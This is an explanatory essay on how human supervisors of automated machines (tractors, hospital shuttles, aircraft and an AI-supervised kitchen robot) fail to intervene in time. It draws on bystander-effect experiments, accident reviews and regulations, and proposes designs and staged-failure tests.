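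For such expensive interventions, a countdown with a veto may work better. When the criterion is met, the machine announces that it will act in one minute unless the supervisor cancels (level 6 on Sheridan's scale). The supervisor at Davis-Besse would have learned at once that the steam generators were dry. He could still have cancelled because his colleagues were about to start a pump, but he would have had to do so deliberately, and if he had hesitated, the cooling would have started. The weakness is that people might cancel every countdown out of habit, especially after a few false ones. The superintendent set a similar deadline by telephone, with an instruction to prepare for feed-and-bleed if no emergency pump was working within a minute, but the supervisor let the minute pass.

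## When several people are watching

At Davis-Besse, one of the shift supervisor's operators twice suggested the emergency cooling. Organisations often add a second watcher in case the first does not act. Suppose the tractor's supervisor stops it in time in 80% of the cases where it needs stopping, and the farm gives an equally good colleague her own screen and button. If the two act independently, both fail in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2), so at least one stops the tractor in time in the other 96%.

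They probably won't act independently, though. Both see the same camera picture, so mud on the lens hides the ditch from both. Each also knows that the other is there, which may make her less likely to press the button. If each woman's chance of pressing it in time falls from 80% to 55%, the pair save the tractor about 80% of the time, about as often as one supervisor working alone. If it falls to 40%, they save it only 64% of the time, less often than one supervisor working alone.

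### Why watchers leave it to each other

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that a person feels less obliged to act because other people could act too. A supervisor may be certain that the tractor is heading into the ditch and still not press the button, because her colleague also has a button.

She may instead take her colleague's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, in which case she doesn't believe anyone needs to act. Her colleague may look calm for the same reason, so each reassures the other while privately wondering about the ditch.

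Deference to rank is a separate cause of inaction. A junior supervisor may believe that the tractor is in danger and that someone should stop it, but leave the decision to a senior colleague. She has no doubt about whose job it is. She may even have full authority to press the button herself, but not want to overrule someone above her.

### Smoke in the waiting room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley began to study these failures after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping, though later researchers have questioned that account. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. They waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

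| People in the room | Smoke reported |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | by 75% of participants |
| Three participants | in 38% of groups |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | by 10% of participants |

If each of three people had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups. Participants who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, among other things. They had noticed it but did not think it was a fire, which suggests that they were relying on the calm of the others.

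Latané and Darley divided helping into five steps: a person has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, work out what to do, and do it. This resembles the chain of steps for stopping the tractor, with responsibility added. Other people's calm affects how a person interprets the event, while diffusion of responsibility affects whether they take responsibility. Being with others can also make people slower to notice. In the smoke experiment, 63% of participants who were alone noticed the smoke within five seconds, compared with 26% of those in company, perhaps because people avoid looking around in front of strangers. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a reference article, also lists audience inhibition, the fear of embarrassment in front of others.

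Another of their experiments from 1968 tested diffusion of responsibility more directly. Participants sat in separate rooms and were talking over an intercom when one speaker seemed to have a seizure. They could not see how the others reacted. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people were listening.

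The larger audience may have made the victim neither safer nor less safe. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one of them helps is 84%, almost the same as with a single listener.

### When the danger is plain

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The reduction was smaller when the situation was dangerous, when the other people were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing, and when they were not strangers.

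A second watcher would still help despite an average effect of this size. By a rough conversion, the effect would lower each supervisor's chance of acting from 80% to about 69%. Two such supervisors would save the tractor about 90% of the time if nothing else linked their failures. That is less than the 96% the farm hoped for, but more than the 80% for one supervisor alone.

An earlier experiment by Fischer shows how much the danger can matter. The British Psychological Society reports that participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those who were with another supposed participant did. When he was large and strong, the figures were 44% and 40%. If both people in a pair were real participants who acted independently at these rates, at least one of them would help the woman about 12% of the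 time when the man was small and 64% when he was large. A companion would therefore make her much less likely to get help when the danger was doubtful, but more likely when it was obvious.

This is a problem for people supervising machines, because a developing hazard is usually unclear at first. A second watcher may therefore help least in the first few seconds, when stopping the machine would be easiest, and most once both watchers can see that an accident is imminent, when it may be too late to prevent it.

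Street fights are seldom so ambiguous. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined 219 public conflicts, from heated arguments to serious violence, filmed by surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, for example by stepping between the people fighting or pulling one of them away. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

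On average, these conflicts had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four (about 23%) intervened. The victim still usually got help because so many people were present. If two people watching a machine each had the same 23% chance of acting, at least one would act only 41% of the time. The conflicts also lasted more than three minutes on average, which gave people time to see that nobody else was stepping in.

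The figure of 90.9% may also overstate how readily bystanders intervene. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene* notes that even a calming touch counted as intervention, and that some bystanders had probably been drinking, which may have made them bolder. Philpot and colleagues also counted everyone present except the two people who began the conflict, so some bystanders were presumably friends of those two. The study is good evidence against the idea that crowds do nothing, but it cannot show whether each person would have been more likely to act if no one else had been there.

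### Pilots who did not speak up

Airline crews are trained and have clear roles. One pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and the first pilot's actions, and speaks up about mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examines how this arrangement fails. It covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had found fault with the crew's actions.

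The NTSB identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and in 53 of the 70 cases the unchallenged error was a cause of the accident. Crews let some kinds of error pass much more often than others:

| Type of error | Errors | Documented as unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Poor awareness of the situation | 19 | 13 |
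| Tactical decision | 51 | 28 |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 |
| Procedure | 73 | 11 |

Two pilots may easily share the same mistaken idea of where they are, which would explain why errors of awareness so often went unchallenged. In 20 of the 28 cases where an error in a tactical decision went unchallenged, the error was a failure to act, such as not breaking off a bad approach. The NTSB points out that such an error may not become obvious at any particular moment. The first officer, who ranks below the captain, may put off speaking in the hope that the captain is about to act. He may also worry that the captain will take a challenge to a decision as a challenge to his authority. Pointing out a forgotten switch is easier because nobody can dispute it.

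In Dekker and Woods's terms, the first officer may see an anomaly, such as excessive speed, without being sure that it is an exception.

First officers made 54 of the 70 failures to monitor or challenge. That is not strong evidence of deference, because captains were flying on more than 80% of the accident flights, which usually left the monitoring to first officers. The high proportion of captains flying is more suggestive, since captains fly only about half of ordinary flights. The aircraft may be less safe when the junior pilot has to correct the senior one. Another possible explanation is that flying occupies a captain's attention. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when the other pilot was. The Board drew no conclusion from the high proportion of captains flying.

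The study also could not establish whether the silent pilots had missed the errors or had noticed them and said nothing. Because a successful challenge usually prevents an accident, the study includes few cases where a second pilot helped. It shows that having two pilots often fails to prevent a crash, but it doesn't measure how many crashes the second pilot prevents.

Someone who seems more knowledgeable can apparently discourage a challenge as effectively as someone of higher rank. In December 1990, a Northwest Airlines DC-9 taxied onto an active runway in fog at Detroit, where a Boeing 727 struck it while taking off. The DC-9's captain had recently returned from a long medical leave and relied on his first officer to know where they were. The NTSB called this a "virtual reversal of roles" and found that it contributed to the crew's failure to stop taxiing.

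### Do two people catch more of a computer's errors?

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that compared people working in pairs with people working alone. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. They did a simplified flying task on a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid signalled when to press a button, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map were always correct, and the students knew this.

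On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the experiment in a journal of aviation psychology.

A student who misses 1.85 of six events misses 31% of them. If the second student had caught events independently and just as well, the pair would have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have failed to detect an improvement of half an event. The result therefore does not show that a second person is useless.

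The study also does not show that responsibility had diffused. In each pair, only the "pilot" could press the buttons. The "co-pilot" was supposed to help monitor but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so he may often have been looking at those. When he did look at the screen, the same aid could mislead him too. A fairer test would give each student a button and no task except watching. NASA ran a similar study with pairs of professional pilots and again found errors of both kinds, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

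Skitka also varied the training. Students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the on-screen instructions made a significant difference.

### A shuttle with two supervisors

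Suppose a driverless shuttle carries patients around a hospital site at 20 km/h. An attendant on board and a supervisor in a control room across town each have a stop button. The supervisor sees the shuttle's camera feeds, including one from the cabin, and a display of the objects its software has detected. A delivery van starts to reverse out of a driveway ahead, and the shuttle does not slow down.

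The attendant and the supervisor may both see that the shuttle is about to hit the van, and each may leave it to the other to stop it. He expects her to act because she has the better display, and she expects him to act because he is on the spot and has no radio delay. Both have a point, but the better placed each thinks the other is, the less likely either is to press the button.

They may also reassure each other without saying a word. The supervisor sees the attendant sitting quietly in the cabin and concludes that the van is further away than it looks. The attendant hears nothing over the intercom and concludes that the software has detected the van. Or the attendant may be sure that there will be a collision and doubt that the supervisor has noticed, but wait for her decision because she is his superior. (Either of them may also simply expect the shuttle to brake.)

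A video would look the same in all these cases, so an investigator would have to ask what the attendant believed about the van and the supervisor. Clearer roles would help if the attendant thought the supervisor was about to press the button, but not if he thought the van was harmless because she had said nothing.

If each watcher waits for the other to act, the shuttle travels much farther before it stops. At 20 km/h it covers 5.6 metres a second. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough to keep standing passengers on their feet, it needs about 5 metres to stop. If both watchers first wait two seconds to see whether the other will act, it travels another 11 metres before braking.

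Tesla has used a similar arrangement. A monitor was also in the car during the two Austin crashes described earlier in which a remote operator drove into a fence and a barricade. The monitor may have assumed that the remote operator could see the obstacle, but the published accounts do not describe what either of them thought.

The attendant and the supervisor may also never have met. Airlines have long trained pilots to work as a crew. According to Shively, Lachter and colleagues, this training, known as crew resource management, later expanded to cabin crew and people on the ground. The shuttle's attendant and supervisor seem to need it just as much.

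### Naming who is responsible

The hospital could make one person responsible for stopping the shuttle. There is good evidence that a personal request changes what bystanders do. In a 1975 experiment by Thomas Moriarty, a researcher left a radio on a beach blanket and an accomplice stole it. Of the people nearby whom the researcher had asked to watch his things, 95% tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% of those he had asked for something trivial.

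Professional operators already know they are responsible, so reminding them may achieve less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator did not significantly change how many automation errors they made. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not show that assigning pilots a duty makes them feel accountable. The first officers in the accidents the NTSB studied were also assigned to monitor the captain.

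Making one person responsible can also give the other a reason to stop watching. If the attendant is responsible for all stops, the supervisor may turn to her paperwork, leaving only one person watching. The hospital could instead make the attendant responsible for everything he can see through the windows and the supervisor responsible for faults that only her display shows. The van would then clearly be his responsibility, but she would still have a reason to watch and would be more likely to be looking when he misses a van.

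### Scripted challenges

With a script, a junior person knows what to say and when. Under the *two-challenge rule*, which some airlines and hospitals teach, someone who sees a danger says so, and says so again if there is no adequate response. If the second challenge also fails, she takes over or calls someone who can. At Davis-Besse, the operator made his suggestion twice, but no rule determined what would happen if the supervisor did not follow it.

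A script should help most against deference, because a junior officer who follows a rule is not being disrespectful. It can also provide the missing moment for speaking up if it requires the monitoring pilot to call out when an approach is still unstable at one of the airline's set heights. The set heights are not enough by themselves, since in two of the accidents the NTSB studied, the captain continued the approach past more than one of them.

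The evidence on training people to challenge is mixed. In a 2009 study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, trainee anaesthetists challenged senior doctors more effectively in a simulator after learning the two-challenge rule than before. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a randomised experiment with experienced anaesthetists, Raemer and colleagues (2016) found that a workshop on speaking up made no difference.

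The NTSB proposed more realistic practice, in which the flying pilot deliberately makes a mistake in the simulator for the other pilot to challenge. Otherwise, a crew that flies well gets no practice in challenging mistakes. The Board acknowledged that pilots might pick up bad habits from making mistakes on purpose, but thought the benefits outweighed this risk.

However, two challenges and a pause for each reply could easily take six seconds, in which the shuttle would travel 33 metres. A script suits a ship on a slow collision course or an aircraft running low on fuel, but the attendant facing the van should press the button before talking.

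### Letting anyone stop the machine

If either watcher can stop the shuttle without the other's agreement, one alert person is enough. Two people who each act correctly 80% of the time, independently, will stop it in 96% of emergencies. If both had to agree, they would stop it in only 64%. Letting either watcher act alone also causes more needless stops. If each watcher stops the shuttle needlessly on 2% of trips, almost 4% of trips will have a needless stop. That is probably acceptable for a slow shuttle that can stand still safely, but not for a drone whose stop control cuts the engine.

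Letting anyone stop the shuttle does not cure diffusion of responsibility, and could even make it worse. Each person can still suppose that someone else will do it. A better rule is that whoever sees the danger must press their button at once, without checking whether the other watcher has done so. This works only if a second press does no harm, so the two buttons should give the same command. If one stopped the shuttle in its lane and the other made it pull over, each watcher would have a reason to wait and see what the other chose.

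The hospital would also need a rule for restarting the shuttle. Suppose the attendant stops the shuttle because a child has run behind it, and the supervisor, who sees only an empty road ahead, restarts it. Both should have to agree before the shuttle moves, so that it stays stopped if they disagree.

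## Designing and testing supervision so that seeing leads to acting

A hospital that gives its shuttle attendant a stop button is relying on a common argument, that a watchful person with a stop button makes a machine safe. When a hazard develops that the machine cannot deal with, this is true only if all of the following happen:

1. The person notices the hazard.
2. She realizes that the machine will not deal with it.
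3. She decides to intervene, which means that she finds the evidence strong enough, accepts the cost and regards the task as hers.
4. She operates the right control in time.
5. The control works and leaves the machine in a safe state.

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. All five then succeed 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time, so about 23 out of 100 emergencies would end in accidents, even though no single step looks weak. To prevent accidents in 99 out of 100 emergencies, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

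A display that made the operator notice every hazard would raise the overall chance of acting in time only from 77% to 81%. If the control worked half the time, the same display would raise it from 41% to 43%. Noticing sooner leaves more time for the later steps, so a display can help a little with those too, but it cannot repair a dead radio link or give a worker permission to stop the machine.

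The figures can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each 95% applies only to cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. For the same reason, a designer can't simply multiply success rates from five separate experiments. For example, people who notice a hazard late are also more likely to run out of time, and an experiment that alerts everyone promptly would not show this. The 28% crash rate on the Volvo track is more useful here because it measures the result of all the steps together.

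A supervisor who fails to stop the machine for a slow hazard can look again ten seconds later. This helps if her mind had only wandered. If each look gives her a 77% chance of stopping the machine, and the two chances are independent, she has a 95% chance overall. But many causes of failure are still present at the second look. A dead radio link is still dead, and a supervisor who expects the machine to cope may go on expecting it until the accident.

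Making every step more reliable is one way to improve supervision. Another is to change what happens when a step fails.

### When doing nothing stops the machine

Usually, the machine keeps running unless a person acts. This arrangement works best when hazards develop slowly, needless stops have minor consequences, and the machine makes mistakes often enough that its supervisor expects them. But if any step from noticing a hazard to acting on it fails, the machine keeps running.

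Improving the machine can also make the supervisor less effective. Suppose a machine gets into trouble a hundred times a year and its supervisor catches 77 cases, which leaves 23 accidents. Engineers then reduce the number of cases to twenty, but she comes to trust the machine and catches only half of them. That leaves ten accidents a year, which is fewer than before but about twice as many as the engineers would predict if they assumed she would still catch 77%.

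The machine can instead be designed to go to a safe state unless a person confirms that it should continue. A tractor could stop at the end of every row until its supervisor approves the turn. If she is distracted, if the link fails, or if she and a colleague each leave the decision to the other, the tractor stays stopped. This works well when the machine has a safe state, delays do little harm, and danger arises at predictable places.

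The main weakness of requiring people to confirm a warning is that they do it out of habit. British trains have long had a system that sounds a horn in the cab when the train approaches a signal that is not green, and applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. The horn sounds the same for caution and red signals, so drivers on a busy line press the button many times a day. In October 1999, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and collided with another train, killing 31 people. The driver had acknowledged the warning, but the public inquiry concluded that he probably believed the signal was clear, since it was hard to see and the sun was low.

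A supervisor who wrongly expects the tractor to turn will approve the turn, just as she would not have pressed the stop button. Requiring confirmation therefore protects much better against absence, delay and broken links than against a mistaken expectation. Direct comparisons of the two arrangements are hard to find, so it is uncertain how much requiring confirmation would improve safety in practice.

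### When the person does the task and automation is the backup

Designers can also let the person do the work and have the automation step in only when she fails, as automatic emergency braking does in many new cars. The driver stays in practice and has no reason to doubt that braking is her job. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them.

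Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested a more ambitious backup at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The analysis includes 89 of the 91 students who took part. Each spent less than three minutes in a desktop driving simulator while doing a number-memory task on a laptop beside it. Some supervised an automated car, with or without a hand on the wheel. Others drove the car themselves, but an eye tracker switched on the automation when they looked away for too long. In half of these backup groups, the automation took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. A final group drove without automation.

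Every participant met a fallen tree, with about five seconds to respond, and later a stationary motorcycle, with about two. The researchers had programmed the automation to drive through both without warning. People supervising it did not respond at all to 16 of 52 obstacles, or 31%. Most of these failures came at the tree, where 10 of the 13 people with their hands off the wheel did nothing. Cabrall and colleagues report that drivers with a backup failed to notice the obstacle or did not try to avoid it in only 3 of 102 cases. These drivers also looked away from the road 54% of the time, compared with 75% for the supervisors.

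Drivers who had the backup hit the obstacle in 45 of the 102 cases, even though these figures make it look very safe. Drivers with no automation hit it in none of their 24 cases. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the car. Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to faults in the way the eye tracker and the automation worked together. For example, a programming error had doubled the time a driver had to look at the road before the car counted her as attentive, from two seconds to four, but a driver who looked up as the motorcycle appeared had only two seconds.

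The 45 collisions cannot be fairly compared with the 16 missing responses, because a supervisor who responded could still have crashed. The experiment therefore does not show which arrangement is safer. It does show that a backup can prevent a person from avoiding a hazard even after they have seen it, decided to act and started to steer. A better backup would hand over control as soon as the driver steered or braked, although it would also do so when a driver steered in panic.

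The backup also made many needless interventions. When looking away was enough to trigger it, the backup controlled the car 56% of the time and slowed it so much that drivers covered 1.9 kilometres instead of 2.5. Adding the condition about the road reduced that share to 17%. Where a display showed drivers that the backup was active, the added condition also raised their satisfaction from 3.9 to 6.3 out of 10.

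For a farm, the greatest drawback of this arrangement is that it saves no labour, because one person can supervise four tractors but cannot drive them all at once.

### When another machine supervises

An AI supervisor does not get bored or fear the farm manager. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, supervise a simulated kitchen robot while a separate model controlled its movements. After every eight seconds of motion, the supervisor checked the camera images and normally let the robot continue. If the robot had made no progress, the supervisor reworded the instruction, for example by describing the vegetable peeler the robot had overlooked. If the robot then failed physically, typically by missing a grasp twice, the supervisor could briefly move the arm itself before handing back control.

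The robot completed 115 of 200 tasks (57.5%) alone and 141 (70.5%) with the supervisor. Under supervision, it completed 37 of the 85 tasks it had failed alone, but it failed 11 that it had completed alone. Some of these changes were luck. When a simple program replaced the supervisor and just repeated the original instruction, the robot completed 17 of the 85 tasks and failed all 11 of the others. It completed 113 tasks in total with the program, so the supervisor's judgment probably added about 28 completed tasks.

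Shen and colleagues also work out when supervision does more good than harm. Let *b* be the share of tasks the robot completes alone, *r* the share of those successes it keeps under supervision, and *s* the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. Supervision pays off if the failures rescued outnumber the successes lost:

(1 − *b*)*s* > *b*(1 − *r*)

For a robot that succeeds 95% of the time and a supervisor that rescues 43.5% of its failures, *r* must be at least about 98%. A better robot has more successes to lose and fewer failures to rescue, so needless interventions do more damage. The same formula applies to a human supervisor.

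Most of the failures under supervision came after the supervisor intervened. It intervened in all 11 lost tasks and in 46 of the 48 that the robot failed both with and without supervision. In three of the lost tasks, a corrective grasp missed and the gripper then stayed closed, which made a second attempt impossible. In another, the supervisor seems to have told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. Of 35 first interventions that directly followed a recorded error, 20 led to success on that part of the task, 13 did not, and two were unclear.

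Drivers on the Volvo track saw the obstacle but acted too late or not at all, whereas the machine supervisor did act but often did not solve the problem. Some of its interventions may also have come too late, since the study records only that they happened, not whether earlier ones would have worked. An alert for lack of progress sounded in only 35 of the 48 tasks that failed both ways.

The supervisor also had more time than it would have on a farm, because the simulated kitchen stood still until it answered. Waiting for its answers took up 87% of the running time, or about five seconds per answer if the robot's motion accounted for the rest. A tractor moving at two metres per second could travel 16 metres between two checks and another 10 before the answer came, which is more than enough to reach the ditch. This kind of machine supervisor is best suited to tedious work where mistakes are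 reversible and the supervised machine can wait.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 adds that organizations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2028 to those built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

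Between them, the two articles cover most of the chain, but they are about what people are able to do. Neither sets a share of emergencies in which a person must actually intervene in time, or requires a test that would measure it. A regulator could argue that oversight which usually fails is not effective, and the Act does require companies to document their assessment of the oversight measures. Still, a company could probably satisfy the text with a good display, a manual and a working button. (Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or tractors, which the Act leaves to separate vehicle laws.)

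UN Regulation 171, which many countries outside the United States apply to driver assistance, goes further by requiring the car to check continually that the driver is engaged. The car must warn her if she looks away for more than about five seconds, make the warnings more urgent if she ignores them, and eventually stop. She must be able to override the system at any time, and manufacturers must report on how it performs after sale.

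The regulation requires evidence that drivers are engaged, which is a stricter standard than being able to intervene but a weaker one than actually intervening. The Volvo drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road in the last seconds. Some also had their hands on the wheel, so a system that checked only eyes and hands would have had no basis for warning them. Manufacturers have to show that drivers can control the car, but the regulation does not set a minimum share of unprepared drivers who must avoid an obstacle that the system has missed.

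The United States does not yet have a federal performance standard for automated driving. According to an opinion piece on Streetsblog, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first one. Earlier that month, it had warned that driverless vehicles were repeatedly obstructing police and other emergency services. The piece argues that the standard should test how a vehicle behaves in such situations, and should define what a remote operator may authorize and how the company records it. These demands are sensible, but an operator with clearly defined powers may still use them too late. If companies have to record interventions, NHTSA could also ask them how long each one took.

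The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of assuming that people will respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had expected pilots to recognize and correct an unwanted activation of MCAS promptly. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many other alarms that the accident crews faced at the same time. The Board recommended that manufacturers account for such alarms when they predict how pilots will respond.

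Companies would need to prove timely intervention only for hazards where their safety case depends on a person, which should address objections that proving it for every hazard would be very expensive. A company that shows its machine stops safely without help would not have to test how fast people intervene. This exemption would also give companies a reason to build such machines.

### Staging failures without warning

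To measure whether people intervene in time, a company can make the machine fail on purpose without telling the supervisor. The test has to resemble her normal work, with the usual number of machines, an ordinary shift and hours in which nothing goes wrong. If failures are frequent, she will expect them. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the pictures, but 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred.

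The testers then record when the hazard first became visible, when the supervisor first looked at it, when she operated a control, when the machine responded, and the last moment when intervening would have worked. They should report every intervention time and count people who never intervened as failures instead of leaving them out. The times also help show which step failed. If she looked early but operated the control late, a short interview may show whether she expected the machine to cope or was waiting for permission.

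The test should also count needless interventions, since otherwise a supervisor could pass by stopping the machine whenever it wobbled. It should include situations that look dangerous but that the machine handles by itself, such as a tractor turning late but safely. A company might set a target of 95% of real failures caught in time and no more than one needless stop per shift. The company should set any alarm's threshold before the test, because it affects both numbers.

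A convincing test needs more people than most of the experiments described so far used. If the true success rate were only 95%, the chance that 59 people would all succeed would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if all 59 succeed, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is above 95%. To show a rate above 99% in the same way, it needs 299 people who all succeed.

A test should count only each person's response to the first staged failure, because that failure changes what they expect. In the Delft experiment, the number of hands-off supervisors who did nothing fell from ten at the first obstacle to two at the second. Some of the ten may have been confused about what they were supposed to do, but a supervisor whose machine first fails after six months could be just as confused.

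Companies can also stage failures during real work. Airport security scanners can insert false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then show the screener whether she caught them. A tractor's software could similarly draw a ditch into the camera picture of a flat field. Regular tests of this kind would probably keep supervisors more alert. But a company that tests its own supervisors this way can't assume that untested supervisors elsewhere would do as well.

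Many studies of remote supervision measure much less than this. The crop-sprayer experiment in Ezeagba's thesis covers only the first step of the chain. Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025) also published the experiment as *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*.

### What awareness questionnaires can't measure

Questionnaires are cheaper than staged failures, and researchers often use them to compare displays. In Wang and colleagues' study of driverless cars and drones, participants rated ten aspects of each trial: three on how demanding the situation was, four on how much attention they had available, and three on how well they understood what was happening. The awareness score is understanding plus available attention minus demand.

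A person can therefore get a higher score without understanding more, just because the task felt easier. Something like this may have happened in the trials where the researchers switched the screens off and participants had only the vibrating vest. Their average score for the car was 23.7, compared with 21.3 for people who had only the camera pictures. For the drone, the averages were 21.5 and 16.0. But the vest alone did not significantly improve the ratings of understanding. It may have helped participants learn where danger was coming from, but a supervisor who can't see anything would still find it hard to judge whether the machine was already braking.

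Participants in that study also had unlimited time to report what they had perceived, so taking longer to give an accurate answer did not lower their score. On a real road, the vehicles (up to three, approaching from about 50 metres at 15 metres per second) would have arrived in a little over three seconds.

People's opinions can even point the wrong way. Panfilov (2017), in *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, of an autonomous farm machine, had 17 people look for faults in a simulated sprayer. With gauges alone they caught 93% of the faults, but with gauges and live video they caught only 84%, probably because the video drew their attention away from the gauges. Yet thirteen of them said afterwards that the video had improved their understanding of the machine, and all of them wanted supervisors to have it, at least on demand. (Their ratings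 during the experiment were better calibrated, as they felt less confident about the gauges when the video was on.)

Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why a display is tiring or confusing, and a low score is a reason to improve the display before an expensive test. But a high score isn't evidence that people would intervene. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found that measures of situation awareness were only modestly related to performance.

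### An audit of one supervisor and four tractors

Suppose a farm has four driverless tractors and one supervisor in an office. Each tractor ploughs 200 rows a day for 50 days, so together they plough 40,000 rows a season. A tractor fails to turn at the ditch once in 10,000 rows, so the farm can expect four missed turns a season. The figures in this audit are invented, except those from Panfilov's experiment, and a real audit would replace them with measurements.

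The tractors move at two metres per second and normally begin to turn about 20 metres before the ditch. A tractor that has not begun to turn by 16 metres is clearly late. It needs one metre to stop, which leaves 15 metres, or 7.5 seconds. The radio link and the brakes take one second of that, so the supervisor has 6.5 seconds to act, which is enough if she is looking at the right screen.

| Step | Assumed success rate, given the earlier steps |
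|---|---|
| She sees the late turn | 80% |
| She realizes that the tractor will not turn | 85% |
| She decides to stop it | 90% |
| She presses the right button in time | 95% |
| The signal arrives and the tractor stops | 98% |
| All five | 57% |

The farm would lose about 1.7 tractors a season. The share of late turns that the supervisor is assumed to see may well be too high. When only the video showed a fault, Panfilov's participants noticed 35% of clogged nozzles and 27% of wrong speeds, but fewer than 3% of wrong boom heights, and never noticed that the machine had left its path. A missed turn is easier to see than a small deviation, but this supervisor watches four machines instead of one. If she saw only 30% of late turns, the farm would lose about three tractors a season.

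The farm could buy a display that always directs her to the right screen. If this raised the success rate of the first step to 100%, she would catch 71% of missed turns and the farm would lose 1.2 tractors. Or the farm could make stopping the default, so that a tractor that has not begun to turn at a certain distance stops by itself and stays stopped until she confirms from the office that it may go on. Suppose this works in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the tractor's position estimate is wrong, so it neither turns nor stops, and she has to catch the mistake as before.

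Much depends on where the tractor stops. If normal turns vary as much as in the earlier alarm example, a tractor set to stop at 16 metres would stop needlessly on 2.3% of rows, or about 18 times a day. Only about one stop in 250 would be for a missed turn, and she might come to approve them all without looking. If she wrongly approved half of the stops for missed turns, the new arrangement would catch 51% of missed turns, fewer than the old one.

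But an automatic stop doesn't need to leave time for a person to respond, so it can trigger much closer to the ditch. If it triggered at 12 metres, the tractor would still stop about 10 metres before the edge, and there would be only about one needless stop all season. Most stops would be necessary, so she would have good reason to look carefully each time.

| Design | Missed turns caught | Tractors lost per season |
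|---|---|---|
| She must press stop | 57% | 1.7 |
| She must press stop, with the better display | 71% | 1.2 |
| Automatic stop at 16 m, half of the real ones wrongly approved | 51% | 2.0 |
| Automatic stop at 12 m, 5% of the real ones wrongly approved | 91% | 0.4 |

The estimate of one needless stop a season assumes that the points where turns begin follow a normal distribution. If very late turns are more common than that distribution predicts, the estimate is too low. The farm can check this by recording where each turn begins for a few weeks before it switches on the automatic stop.

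The farm should also consider what happens if all four tractors fail together, which could happen if, for example, they depend on the same satellite correction signal. If the tractors stop automatically when they lose the signal, they will stand in the field until the operator is free. Without automatic stops, she might have to stop several tractors within a few seconds, so the farm should at least give her one button that stops them all.

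When the hazard is a person in a tractor's path, the farm should not count on the supervisor at all. Suppose the tractors' sensors miss someone once in ten seasons. If she stopped the tractor in 57% of those cases, a tractor would still hit someone about once in 23 seasons, and a thousand such farms would have about 43 accidents a year. The farm needs a second kind of sensor, a bumper that stops the tractor on contact, or a fence and a rule that nobody enters the field while the tractors are moving.

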